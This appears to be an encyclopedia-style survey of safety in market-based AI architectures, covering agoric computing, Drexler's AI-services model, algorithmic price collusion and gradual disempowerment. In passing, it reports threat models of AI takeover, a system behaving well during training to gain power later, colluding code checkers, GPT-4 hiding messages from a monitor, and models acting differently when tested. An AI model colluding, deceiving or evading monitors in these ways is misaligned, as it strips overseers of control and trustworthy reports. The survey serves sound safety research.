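# Safety of market-based AI architectures in which many narrow systems trade services

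## What a market of AI services is and what could go wrong in it

A market-based AI architecture is a system of many AI components that allocate work and computing resources by buying and selling. Each component does a limited job for a price, and the system gets its broad ability by combining these jobs. The usual alternative discussed for advanced AI is a unified agent, a single system that plans across many domains in pursuit of its own lasting goals. Some researchers have proposed the market as the safer design, reasoning that a component with a narrow task, a small budget and rivals for its work is badly placed to act against the people it serves. An early version of the idea is agoric computing, a 1988 proposal by Mark Miller and Eric Drexler for software objects that trade with one another. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a later version, Comprehensive AI Services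 (CAIS), which models general AI as a growing set of services rather than a single agent.

Few such markets exist yet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, found that as of mid-2026 organisations rarely connected AI agents to one another deliberately. The study drew on consultations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. Most of the evidence on safety therefore concerns parts of a market, such as programs that set prices, or small trial versions of a whole one.

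### One job, done two ways

Suppose an investment firm wants a report on a company's finances. A unified agent would find the news and the company's filings, pick out the figures, run the calculations and write the text, all by itself. It would choose its own intermediate steps and carry its goals and whatever it had learned into the next job.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, divides the same job among four agents. Agent A takes the order and assigns the parts. Agent B searches for market news and filings, Agent C extracts quantities such as revenue and net income, and Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trend. Agent A then combines the results into a summary that none of the four could have produced alone.

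In this arrangement, B, C and D are services. According to the definition on the discussion site LessWrong, a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The client is whoever orders and pays for the work. One system can be both a service and a client. Agent A, for example, is a service to the firm and a client of Agent C.

Delegation becomes a market when services compete for A's work. For example, A could announce that it needs figures from forty filings and hold an auction in which services bid a price. Suppose two parsing services bid 10 and 14. Under a second-price rule, A hires the lower bidder and pays it 14, the losing bid. If the lower bidder's cost is 10, it has no reason to exaggerate that cost. It would still be paid 14 if it bid 13, and it would lose the job and a profit of 4 if it bid 15.

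The rule works only if the winner has a rival that bids independently. If the losing service agreed to bid 20, at no cost to itself, the winner would collect 20. A lone bidder can take advantage of the auction without any such agreement. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) reverses the direction of payment, so that agents bid to take over a job in its current state. In that design, an agent with no competitor for a step offers the bare minimum.

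The economic case for the market depends on services being able to predict which tasks they can complete. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) models this with two agents, one cheap and less able, the other expensive and more able. Each can tell before bidding whether it can do the task. As an illustration, suppose the task is worth 100 to the client, the cheap agent costs 10 and succeeds half the time, the expensive one costs 30 and succeeds 80% of the time, and their successes are independent. Always hiring the expensive agent yields 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 50 on average. Always hiring the cheap one yields 40, and running both yields 0.9 × 100 − 40 = 50. In the market, the cheap agent takes every task it can do, the expensive agent takes the remaining tasks it can do, and neither attempts the rest. This yields an average of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 70 = 73.

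Researchers use the word "auction" loosely. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents bid with short plans, which a formula scores for cost and value. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) treats single steps of reasoning as items for sale and awards them using corrected estimates of competence. Fradkin and Krishnan do not count the strategy auctions as a true market, because the agents do not price their own expected success and cost. They call their own trial system only market-like, since its operator assigns the work and pays the running costs. This difference matters for safety because an operator who assigns all the work keeps a central point of control, which a market of independent buyers and sellers would lack.

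### Takeover, collusion and a loss of control that nobody seeks

Takeover means that one AI system, or several acting together, seizes decisive power against the will of the people they serve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the standard reasoning. Systems whose goals conflict with human interests may prefer a world under their own full control, and a capable one could behave well during training and afterwards in order to gain power later. A parsing service that keeps nothing from one job to the next seems unlikely to take over alone, but Tomašev and colleagues describe how a group of systems could acquire the necessary ability. They use the term patchwork AGI for general capability that arises from many less general agents working together, with no single agent possessing it. A developer can test one model before release, but if a network became generally capable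 because somebody introduced a better way of distributing tasks, people might not notice.

Collusion is narrower. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define it as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Two parsing services that keep their prices high at Agent A's expense are colluding. So are a code-writing service and the service that checks its code, if the checker passes work it should reject. The overcharge costs the client money, while the false check removes a safeguard. Hammond and colleagues point out that many proposals for safe AI depend on systems not colluding in this way.

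People could also lose control of AI systems even if no system tries to take control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes an active form, in which systems circumvent or oppose oversight, from a passive form, in which people delegate important decisions because of competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems.

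Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of the passive form in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In the investment firm example, an analyst at first reads every report. Then a competitor lets its agents trade on the reports directly and moves faster, and the firm must follow or lose business. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same pressure would act on firms, governments and cultural institutions "without any coordinated power-seeking". They also argue that economies serve people because production follows what people want and depends on their work. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and labour receives around 60%. If AI systems did most of the work, production would depend less on people in both ways, even while measured growth looked healthy.

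Drexler disagrees with one step in this chain, arguing that competitive pressures provide little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. Whether he is right depends on how much speed and quality are lost when a human makes the top-level decisions. The loss may be large in high-frequency trading but perhaps very small when choosing a company's purpose.

Collusion and the passive loss of control can both happen without a takeover. Collusion requires only that systems gain more from cooperating in some small matter than from competing. Even programs that handle only prices can meet that condition, and Hammond and colleagues stress that systems may learn to collude even if no developer intends it. The passive loss of control requires no cooperation between systems, and it can happen even when every service does exactly what its client asked. Reid and colleagues use the term diffuse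 causation for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive step. They also describe surges in which many agents respond to the same signal at once and destabilise the market they share. These events often harm people who took no part in the trade, which economists call an externality, so buyers and sellers have little reason to prevent them.

One failure can also lead to another. Hammond and colleagues warn that colluding systems might acquire abilities or goals that none of them has separately, which would again raise the problem of takeover by a group.

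### A game with two sellers

Economists have studied collusion for much longer than AI researchers have, and a small game can introduce most of their terms. Two sellers offer the same service, and each unit costs a seller 10 to provide. There are 100 customers, each of whom buys one unit and will pay up to 20. The sellers set their prices at the same time, and customers go to the cheaper one or split evenly if the prices are equal. This is an example of Bertrand competition, a model in which sellers set prices and customers choose among them.

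If both sellers charge 20, each serves 50 customers at a margin of 10 and earns 500. If one cuts its price to 19, it serves all 100 customers at a margin of 9 and earns 900, while the other earns nothing. The other seller can respond by charging 18, and the undercutting can continue until the price reaches 10. At that point both sellers make zero profit, a further cut would mean selling at a loss, and a seller that raised its price would lose all its customers. This is the competitive price, which is the price in the one-shot equilibrium, where no seller gains by changing its price alone. A single owner of both businesses would charge 20, the monopoly price, and earn 1,000. Any price above 10 is supracompetitive.

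Comparing markets of different sizes requires a common scale. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, use the profit gain:

profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The formula uses average profit per seller. A profit gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means full collusion. If the two sellers settle on a price of 16, each earns 50 × 6 = 300, and the profit gain is (300 − 0) / (500 − 0) = 0.6.

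| Price of seller A | Price of seller B | Profit of A | Profit of B | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 16 | 300 | 300 | 0.6 |
| 19 | 20 | 900 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 500 | 500 | 1 |

A high profit gain does not always mean that sellers are colluding. In the line with prices of 19 and 20, one seller has just undercut the other, yet the gain is 0.9 because the average of 900 and 0 is 450. For this reason, Calvano and colleagues measure profits only after behaviour has settled. A small gain can also appear without collusion. If sellers can quote only whole numbers, both may stay at 12 because cutting to 11 would double a seller's customers but halve its margin. The gain is then 0.2. Calvano and colleagues report a similar effect in their simulated market, where rounding the competitive price up to the nearest permitted price produces a gain of about 12%.

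High prices alone do not prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues use the word only for prices that rest on "a reward-punishment scheme", in which sellers can expect rivals to retaliate if they cut their prices and to keep prices high if they do the same. Two badly trained programs might both charge 16 because neither has discovered that 15 would be more profitable. A competitor with better software would soon exploit them. Programs that charge 16 because each has learned that a cut brings retaliation are much harder to dislodge from that price.

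Collusion is explicit when the parties agree by communicating, for instance by exchanging messages and settling on a price of 20. It is tacit when they reach the same outcome without communicating, by responding to each other's prices. A seller that matches its rival's every price cut, and returns to 20 whenever its rival does, can teach the rival not to cut. Whether this works depends on whether the sellers meet again and how much they value later profit, because in a single round a seller earns 900 by undercutting and only 500 by staying at 20. Competition law typically targets explicit agreements, so tacit collusion can harm customers just as much without breaking the rules.

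With AI systems, the line between explicit and tacit collusion can blur. Hammond and colleagues note that two sellers may make the same decisions without communicating or having dealt with each other before, because they run on the same underlying model and reason alike. Messages can also go unnoticed. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, a 2023 language model, passed hidden messages in ordinary-looking text 26% of the time without being detected by an equally capable system monitoring it.

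### How the sellers learn

Much of the evidence on pricing comes from reinforcement learning. Without being told which prices are good, a program tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and over many trials shifts towards the actions that have brought high rewards.

Q-learning is a simple version that keeps a table. Each row is a situation, such as the prices both sellers charged last time, each column is a price the program could charge now, and each cell holds an estimate of what that choice is worth. After every round the program adjusts one cell:

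new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

α is the learning rate, and δ is the discount factor, the weight on the next period's payoff. Suppose that α is 0.1, that the program ignores the future (δ = 0), and that its estimate for charging 19 against a rival at 20 is 400. If it charges 19 and earns 900, the new estimate is 0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 900 = 450. In the basic experiment of Calvano and colleagues, 15 permitted prices and a memory of one round make a table of 3,375 cells. The program has to visit each cell many times, so learning can take hundreds of thousands of rounds. Under known conditions, a single Q-learning program in a stable environment will reach the best policy, but this isn't guaranteed when two programs face each other, because each keeps changing the environment in which the other learns.

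Reid and colleagues describe a language-model agent as a large language model inside software that repeatedly has it plan a step, act through tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and observe the result. Unlike the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues, which began with no knowledge of their market and could not communicate, a language-model agent starts with whatever it learned about prices, rivals and cartels from its training text. It can also write to other agents in plain language, which makes explicit collusion possible.

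### What each kind of evidence can establish

Claims about markets of AI services rest on very different kinds of evidence. The case for gradual disempowerment currently rests mainly on argument. Such an argument can show how a failure could plausibly happen and which step the conclusion depends on, but not how often the failure would occur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges the same limit for risks from future capabilities in general, where the evidence consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

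Fradkin and Krishnan prove that the market in their model never does worse than assigning all the work to one agent or running both at once, provided that each agent knows what it can do. They then tested this assumption with six language models on 93 software repair tasks. The models solved between 75% and 81% of the tasks, but their average forecasts of their own success ranged from 61% to 93%. The theorem remains valid, but it does not describe a market made up of those models, because they do not meet its assumption.

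Building the system shows what happens when the assumptions fail. Fradkin and Krishnan let the six models bid for 50 of the tasks. The market solved 23, compared with 27 when a single model read the task descriptions and assigned the work centrally. An overconfident model had bid aggressively and crowded out better-suited workers. But an earlier run of nominally the same market had solved 29, so the gap between the two market runs was larger than the gap between the market and the central planner. A working system can show that a design is feasible and where it fails, but one or two small trials cannot establish whether it outperforms the alternatives.

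Controlled experiments are better at finding causes. An experimenter can delete two sellers' memory of past prices, which makes retaliation impossible, and see whether high prices survive. But experiments are less realistic. Calvano and colleagues present their simulations as a proof of concept and leave open whether learning would be fast enough to matter in a real market. Results from language-model agents are also harder to trust because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. An agent that competes honestly in a laboratory market may therefore act differently in a real one.

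Field data come from real markets. Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations, whose margins rose after they adopted pricing software. Such data can show that customers paid more and roughly when the increase began. It is harder to tell why prices rose, because collusion leaves few clear traces in market outcomes and firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works.

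## The design proposals, from agoric computing to AI services

Miller and Drexler presented agoric computing in three papers published together in 1988. Their main subject was coordination rather than AI safety. Many people were writing programs for networks of very different machines, and no single programmer or operating system knew enough to decide which program should get which resource. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) set out the general scheme. *Incentive Engineering* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) worked out auctions and rents for processor time and memory, and *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) compared markets with biological ecosystems. When Drexler returned to the subject in 2019, he kept the separate components and the competition between them but said little about prices.

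### Property, prices and rent inside a computer

Miller and Drexler use the word "object" for any piece of software that does a job, from a small routine to a large database. In early programs, one part could change data that another part relied on, which caused errors. Programmers responded with encapsulation, which lets other objects interact with an object's data and code only by sending it messages. *Markets and Computation* compares this to property rights, which let owners plan because nobody else can alter what they own. An object's code can likewise depend on its data because no other object can change that data directly.

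The same principle covers access. An object can send a message only to objects it holds a reference to, and it can get a reference in three ways: its creator supplies one at the start, another object that has the reference passes it on, or it creates the other object itself. Computer scientists call this capability security. In the investment firm example, a parsing service that holds no reference to the firm's bank account cannot order a payment, however intelligent the service is.

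Miller and Drexler then extend ownership to computing resources. Many operating systems gave each running process an equal turn on the processor, so a program could get more time simply by starting more processes. In an agoric system it would have to buy that time. Machine owners charge objects for processing and storage, and objects pass these costs on to their clients, usually adding a royalty for their programmers. Suppose a parsing object pays 4 for machine use, adds a royalty of 1 and charges 5. A summarising object pays that 5 and another 4 for its own machine use, adds a royalty of 2 and charges the user 11. If the user owns the machine, 8 of the 11 comes back to them, and their net cost is the 3 in royalties.

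Prices also help an object decide whether to keep a computed result in memory or compute it again when someone asks. If computing it costs 2 units of currency and five requests arrive each hour, storing it is worth up to 10 units an hour. When memory becomes scarce and its price rises, objects discard the least valuable stored results without instructions from a central scheduler.

For processor time, *Incentive Engineering* proposes a second-price auction of each time slice, which goes to the highest bidder. A plain sealed-bid auction would fail here for a reason peculiar to computers. A process can raise its bid only while it is running, so one that bids below the going price never wakes up to find out. Drexler and Miller therefore let bids rise automatically:

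current bid = opening bid + rate of increase × time waited

Suppose urgent processes keep arriving with bids of 12, while a less urgent one opens at 0 and rises by 3 per time slice. After five slices its bid stands at 15, and it wins the next slice for 12. A cap on opening bids guarantees that a process on the fastest-rising track eventually runs, as long as it can pay, because no newcomer can get ahead of it once its bid has passed the cap.

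Objects rent memory from landlord objects, which own the storage and set the rent by auction. A busy object pays its rent from the fees it earns, while an object that is rarely used but important charges a retainer to the clients that might need it. Drexler and Miller's example is an object containing plans for the next asteroid impact. If nobody will pay for an object, it runs out of money and the landlord evicts it. This replaces garbage collection, the routine deletion of data that no program needs any more. It also removes abandoned objects that ordinary methods miss when machine owners distrust one another. For example, three abandoned objects on three companies' machines may each refer to the next, so that all of them appear to be in use. Under the rent scheme, they have no outside income, so they eventually run out of money and their landlords evict them.

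Each client has an incentive to let the others pay the retainers that keep an object in memory. Drexler and Miller therefore treat a retainer as an investment, in which whoever later uses the object pays a surcharge to the clients that paid retainers. But an object could embezzle the surcharge or understate its costs to attract clients, and Drexler and Miller acknowledge that many of their algorithms make sense only among objects that trust one another to follow them.

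A simple object cannot negotiate rent, so the design gives it business agents, separate objects that bid, choose suppliers and set prices on its behalf. For example, a program that needs a lookup table can get one from a specialist agent, which supplies a trial version, monitors how the program uses it and switches to a better design if one exists. Other objects sell reputation information. Since a cheat could easily return under a new name, Miller and Drexler expect buyers to look for sellers with good records rather than avoid sellers with bad ones. A newcomer without a record can post a cash bond.

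### What access limits prevent and what prices prevent

An AI program called EURISKO shows why Miller and Drexler thought access limits were not enough. Its rules of thumb rated one another for "interestingness", and a higher rating brought more processing time. Without breaking into anything, one rule reached the maximum rating by listing itself as a creator of whatever the others rated as interesting. Doug Lenat, who wrote the program, responded by making some rules unmodifiable, which also stopped those rules from improving.

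Miller and Drexler would replace the ratings with money that the rules cannot create. Suppose two useless rules start with 100 each, and every round each pays the other 10 for praise and pays 1 for processing. The payments between them cancel out, and both are bankrupt after 100 rounds. This happens even if no one recognises that the rules are useless, so using money is a stronger protection than a list of forbidden tricks.

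However, bankruptcy removes only groups that nobody outside is paying, which leaves a large gap. The code-writing service and the dishonest checker in the previous section have a paying client, and they can share its money until the client notices. The table lists each protection in the 1988 design and its limits.

| Threat | Protection | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| An object reads or alters another's data | Access limits | A flaw in the underlying system |
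| An object gives orders to a system outside its job | Access limits | Another object passes it the reference |
| An object uses machine time at others' expense | Ownership of resources, then prices | A rich object outbids everyone |
| Objects reward one another for nothing | Prices in money they cannot create | A deceived client keeps paying |
| A seller delivers less than it promised | Cautious buyers and reputations | Buyers cannot judge the work |
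| One seller dominates a trade | None built in | Miller and Drexler leave it to experiment |

Miller and Drexler address fraud by analogy with the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or cheat each other. The winner, called Tit for Tat, cooperated first and then copied its opponent's last move. In Miller and Drexler's own simulation, cheating strategies flourished while there were trusting victims to exploit, then died out. They infer that wary buyers would drive out dishonest sellers. This is reasonable where buyers can check what they receive, but readiness to retaliate can also support collusion between sellers.

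Miller and Drexler also argue that a computational market can largely avoid externalities, because processor time and memory have no equivalent of polluted air. That holds for resources inside the machine, but in *Markets and Computation* they also imagine objects that lease space for new hardware and hire people, and once software acts outside the computer, externalities return. Miller and Drexler are more cautious in the 1988 papers about how programs will behave. The management scholar Thomas Malone had argued that designers could simply build market participants that do not exploit one another. Miller and Drexler reply that this works only within something like a single firm. In an open system, people with different goals write the programs, and software that evolves under market pressure may become opportunistic even if nobody designed it that way.

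### Why agoric computing did not spread

Miller and Drexler asked in 1988 why nobody had already built such a system. Better programming tools had allowed small teams who trusted one another to manage larger and larger programs, so there was no urgent need. Academic programmers, who ran much of the early networks, already rewarded useful software with reputation. Above all, every sale in a market requires accounting and perhaps negotiation, and for a small task this overhead outweighs the gain from better allocation. The economist Ronald Coase had given a similar explanation of why firms exist, and Miller and Drexler expected objects to group into "firms" that used no prices internally. They also knew of no programming language for open networks that could account for resources as they needed.

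Parts of the design did find uses. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025, first released in 2009) describes an auction of long-term computing quotas among users inside Google. Miller's later work concentrated on access. The reading list of Agoric, the company where he became chief scientist, is mostly about capability security and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreements automatically. Charging for each use is also now common in AI, where companies keep models on their own servers and bill by the amount of text processed. Those prices help pay for the service, but they don't allocate resources among its components, which is what the agoric design intended prices to do.

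### Improvement without a self-improving agent

The 2019 report responded to a scenario that worried many AI safety researchers, in which a unified agent rewrites its own code, becomes better at rewriting it and soon outgrows human control. Drexler pointed out that AI development already worked differently. Developers used a growing set of automated tools to produce, say, a translation system, and that system translated text but did no AI development. If AI gradually took over the developers' tasks, progress could speed up enormously even though no component modified itself.

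On this account, general intelligence is the ability to supply new services on demand. Suppose a city wants a system that checks building plans. One service clarifies the request with the city. Others predict what people would object to, propose designs, train candidate systems and try to make them fail. After release, monitoring services collect errors from every installation, and the developers train and test a new version. Each version stays fixed between updates, so the city uses the same system that the testers examined.

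Central development also has a commercial advantage. In Drexler's example of a fleet of self-driving cars, a thousand cars that pool their data gather a given amount of experience in a thousandth of the time one car would need, and they share the cost of training. Cars that each learned alone would improve more slowly, and they would also change on the road after testing had ended. In this example, central development is both safer and more profitable, which matters to Drexler's case because he wants developers to adopt it without being forced to.

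He then lists limits that developers can impose at a component's boundary, even if nobody understands what happens inside it:

- **Information.** A component cannot use or pass on what it never received and cannot infer.
- **Memory.** The system can erase everything a component stored during one job before it starts the next.
- **Time and computing power.** A component with a tight budget has little to spare for activities that do not help with its task.
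- **Other services.** A monitor can watch which services a component calls. A system that organises food production has good reason to call a delivery service, but a request for help with making a nerve poison should raise an alarm.

Drexler argues that strongly optimising an AI system for a bounded task, while charging it for every resource it uses, removes abilities the task does not need. This challenges the common assumption that stronger optimisation makes a system more dangerous. Just as a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers, he writes, an efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path". The system may still need wide knowledge of history, psychology and engineering to translate well. Drexler considers it safe because its work begins with one text and ends with another, and nothing in the task rewards it for influencing the world afterwards.

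### Risks that remain in a world of services

In Section 14 of the report, "The AI-services model brings ample risks", Drexler warns that services that can build any AI system can build a dangerous unified agent. He thinks somebody will probably build one unless others actively prevent it, and he hopes that strong defensive services will exist by then. Criminals and hostile governments can also buy services. Legitimate services can destroy jobs, businesses and privacy, and others may please the people they harm, as addictive games already do.

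The last risk on his list, and the most directly relevant to market designs, is that services working together might begin to behave like an agent although nobody intended it. Drexler calls for research into the conditions under which this happens. He also expects people to build adaptive systems with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. Elsewhere he imagines a learning system with internet access that is told to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in share prices and then cause the fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

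That example is a problem for any proposal that relies on a market to keep services in check. The system in it has clients, or at least owners, and earns a great deal, so no price mechanism would remove it. If anything stops it, it will be a limit on its access to power grids and news outlets, or a law that makes its owners pay for the damage. Drexler himself says there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. A buyer can loosen the limits one at a time, by allowing a longer task or a little more memory, and each step may look like an ordinary product improvement.

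### Can services compete with a unified agent?

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition favors AIs that act over AIs that only give advice, because waiting for a person to act on the advice is slow and expensive. Branwen also thinks that systems able to act will become more intelligent, because choosing which data to collect, which experiment to run or which calculation to spend time on is itself a kind of action. A system that learns to make these choices well will outperform one that passively receives its data.

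Drexler accepts much of this. His services include agents that plan, explore and act, and he describes research on "curious" learning systems with approval. But he does not accept that a system that acts must also have lasting goals. A program can explore millions of simulated situations during training and then be released as a fixed version that performs one bounded job. Branwen's argument is therefore strong against a market of passive advisers but weaker against Drexler's proposal. Buyers would still create pressure to loosen the bounds, because they will pay for a service that remembers its clients and runs a project for a year if it is more useful than one that forgets everything overnight.

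The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) that services powerful enough to do the most valuable work may be about as hard to make safe as a unified agent, while weak services are easier to make safe but hard to combine into something competitive. For example, a single service that could write a good five-year strategy for a company would need to understand rivals, regulators and staff, and to plan far ahead. The company could instead buy parsing, forecasting and arithmetic from narrow services, but some component would still have to turn the results into a strategy, and that component would pose the same difficulty.

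Drexler replies that coordination can also be divided. Several services can propose strategies, others can criticise them, and people can choose. He also argues that oversight often improves the product, because the client knows what it wants. His answer works best when a plan can be written down and judged before anyone acts on it, as with an aircraft design. It works less well when the plan must change from hour to hour, or when the critics share the proposer's blind spots.

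Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, wrote a widely read summary of the report in 2019. He found it plausible that broad collections of services would arrive before unified agents, but he doubted that services would stay ahead. An integrated system might be more efficient, which would give people a reason to build one later. Separate services have to communicate through an agreed interface, and they lose whatever it leaves out. For example, a parsing service that returns a table of revenues may drop the footnote that explains why one figure is misleading, while a single system that reads the filing and writes the report still has that footnote.

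Drexler's main counterargument was that there was no reason to expect an advantage from training one undifferentiated system to converse, drive and do research. In 2019, learning systems had trouble transferring skills even between similar video games, so he expected developers to get better results by training each skill in depth and then combining them.

### One general model behind many services

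OpenAI published GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report. Its successors are foundation models, which a developer trains once on very broad data and then adapts to many uses. Training on text produced translation, programming, conversation and mathematical reasoning in the same model, while Drexler had expected to find these skills in separate products. This is the most serious objection to his 2019 picture. A model used to translate a contract can usually also write software and plan a marketing campaign.

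The objection weakens some of the proposed protections much more than others. Developers still train a model in one process and release it in fixed versions, and they can still wipe its working memory after a job and restrict the tools it can call. But they can no longer assume that a component lacks abilities outside its task, or that it has never seen the relevant information. A service built on a general model is narrow because of its instructions and permissions. Safety then depends heavily on the access limits that Miller and Drexler described in 1988, which now have to contain a component that may be able to look for ways around them.

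Drexler revisited the report in a 2023 LessWrong post, *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*. He conceded that language models had diverged far from what he had anticipated, but he thought the abstract model of AI development still fitted well. His defence has some force, because a language model can play many roles without pursuing a goal of its own across all of them, and developers do combine models with search engines, calculators and other models. However, with this defence Drexler can keep his account of how the services are organised but not the claim that each one can do little else.

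The available evidence suggests that deployed systems tend to use a few general models rather than many specialised ones. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, studied 20 deployed systems in depth, and found that 70% relied on prompting off-the-shelf models rather than adjusting a model's weights. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic described a research product in which a lead agent divides a question among several subagents. The lead ran on one of the company's general models, and the subagents ran on a smaller general model from the same family. On an internal test, this team outperformed a single copy of the larger model by 90%, although such systems processed about fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat. The division of labour came from instructions, and the lead agent assigned the work without using prices.

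The six bidders in Fradkin and Krishnan's trial market also had much more similar specialities than a plumber and an electrician do. This evidence doesn't cover all AI systems, and it leaves out older specialised products, such as fraud detectors and speech recognisers, that are still widely used. But among newer systems that plan and use tools, a "specialist" is often a general model with a particular set of instructions.

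Tomašev and colleagues, the Google DeepMind group behind the four-agent example, expect economics to push the other way. They argue that a frontier model is a one-size-fits-all product that costs too much for most tasks, so businesses will choose cheaper models that are good enough, and a market of specialised agents will grow to serve them. Which model is cheaper overall depends on how much an error costs. Suppose parsing a filing costs 1 with a frontier model, which makes an error 1% of the time, and 0.05 with a small specialist, which makes an error 5% of the time. If an error costs the client 10, the expected total is 1.10 for the frontier model and 0.55 for the specialist. If an error costs 100, the totals are 2.00 and 5.05.

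Specialisation should therefore spread first through cheap, repetitive work in which mistakes do little harm. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), at the chipmaker Nvidia, examined three open-source agent systems and estimated that small models could handle between 40% and 70% of the calls those systems made to large ones. Their forecast fits the expectation that simple work will go first, because it leaves the hardest steps, including much of the planning, with the large models. A market that developed in this way would have many narrow suppliers and a few general models coordinating them.

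The concentration matters for safety because Drexler wants independent services to criticise one another's work, and he calls diversity among AI systems essential for this. If a code-writing service and the service that checks its code run on the same general model, a flaw that one misses is more likely to be missed by the other, even if different companies sell them. Small specialist systems add less diversity than their number suggests when their developers have adapted them from the same original model. A client that wants an independent check would have to ask which model each seller uses, because it cannot infer this from the price.

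## Theory of whether a market of services acts as one agent

The last risk on Drexler's list was that services working together might begin to behave like an agent. A market that acted as one agent would bring back the danger it was supposed to avoid. Decision theory and economics seem to conflict on whether a market would do so, partly because "acting as one agent" can mean several things.

### Expected utility and Drexler's objections

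The standard model of a rational agent is an expected-utility maximiser. It assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and takes the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Suppose a service can accept a safe job that pays 40 or a gamble that pays 100 half the time and nothing otherwise. If utility equals money, the gamble scores 50 and the safe job 40, so the service takes the gamble. If utility is the square root of money, the gamble scores 5 and the safe job about 6.3, so it takes the safe job.

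John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that any agent whose choices meet a few conditions must choose as if it were maximising expected utility. One condition is completeness: the agent can rank any two options or count them as equally good. Another is that its rankings never run in a circle. An agent that would pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A would lose money on every round. This suggests an argument for treating a market as one agent. Competition ruins traders who waste money, so a market that has been through enough competition ought to meet the conditions too.

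Drexler answers that meeting the conditions for rationality means very little. A program that never acts meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because inconsistency requires at least two actions. His translation system can therefore be perfectly rational in this sense without lasting goals.

He also points out that there is no standard way to combine the utilities of several agents. Suppose plan X is worth 3 to one service and 1 to another, while plan Y is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. The totals are 4 and 3, which favours X. But a utility scale has no natural unit. If we multiply all the second service's utilities by 10, it makes the same choices as before, but the totals become 13 and 21, which favours Y.

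Rational players also don't always reach a Pareto optimal outcome, in which nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. The two sellers who undercut each other from 20 down to 10 both ended with no profit, although each could have earned 500. A single owner of both businesses would never have cut prices this way. Drexler considers such failures to cooperate useful, because the client gets the lower price. The client can also ask one service to criticise another's work, which would make no sense if the two were a single entity.

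His remaining argument concerns instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. Drexler replies that this holds only for goals of indefinite scope and duration. He accepts that an economy of services would show all these tendencies as a whole, because useful software stays in use, research improves it, and firms gain resources by selling things. But he calls these tendencies tropisms, the biological term for growth like a plant's bending towards light, and thinks that seeing a will behind them is as misleading as attributing one to an ecosystem.

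The distinction matters most for deception. A market that had only tropisms, like a plant, could not pretend to be harmless while it waited for an opportunity. It could still crowd people out without intending to. Drexler's concern about agents emerging unintentionally comes from evolution, which produced powerful agents from much simpler systems.

### Groups with vetoes, and what contracts do to them

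In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth gives a more precise reason why a market might not be a single maximiser. He considers a committee that changes what it has only if every member agrees. In a later version of the example, two friends, David and John, share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

| Topping | Utility to David | Utility to John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
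| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes the reverse. These refusals alone don't rule out a single ranking, because one person who liked the two toppings equally might also decline both swaps. The friends also refuse to swap between anchovy and pepperoni in either direction, so a single ranking would have to place all three toppings level. But they do swap mushroom for pepperoni, which both prefer. No single ranking fits all these choices, even though nobody can exploit the pair by leading them through a cycle of swaps.

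A market resembles this committee because each trader can refuse a trade. Wentworth adds that the distribution of wealth acts as a hidden variable. Two markets with the same prices today may respond differently to the same offer tomorrow because different traders hold the money. The traders will never spontaneously vote to redistribute it, so the market has no preference between distributions.

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind, after an argument from the AI researcher Nate Soares. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) point out in *Why Not Subagents?* that the friends can do better by signing a contract. John promises to allow some swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David allows some swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that over 100 evenings they would have had mushroom 50 times and anchovy 50 times. The contract turns 20 mushroom evenings into anchovy and 20 anchovy evenings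 into pepperoni, so they have mushroom 30 times, anchovy 50 times, and pepperoni 20 times. David's total utility rises from 200 to 220 and John's from 150 to 170.

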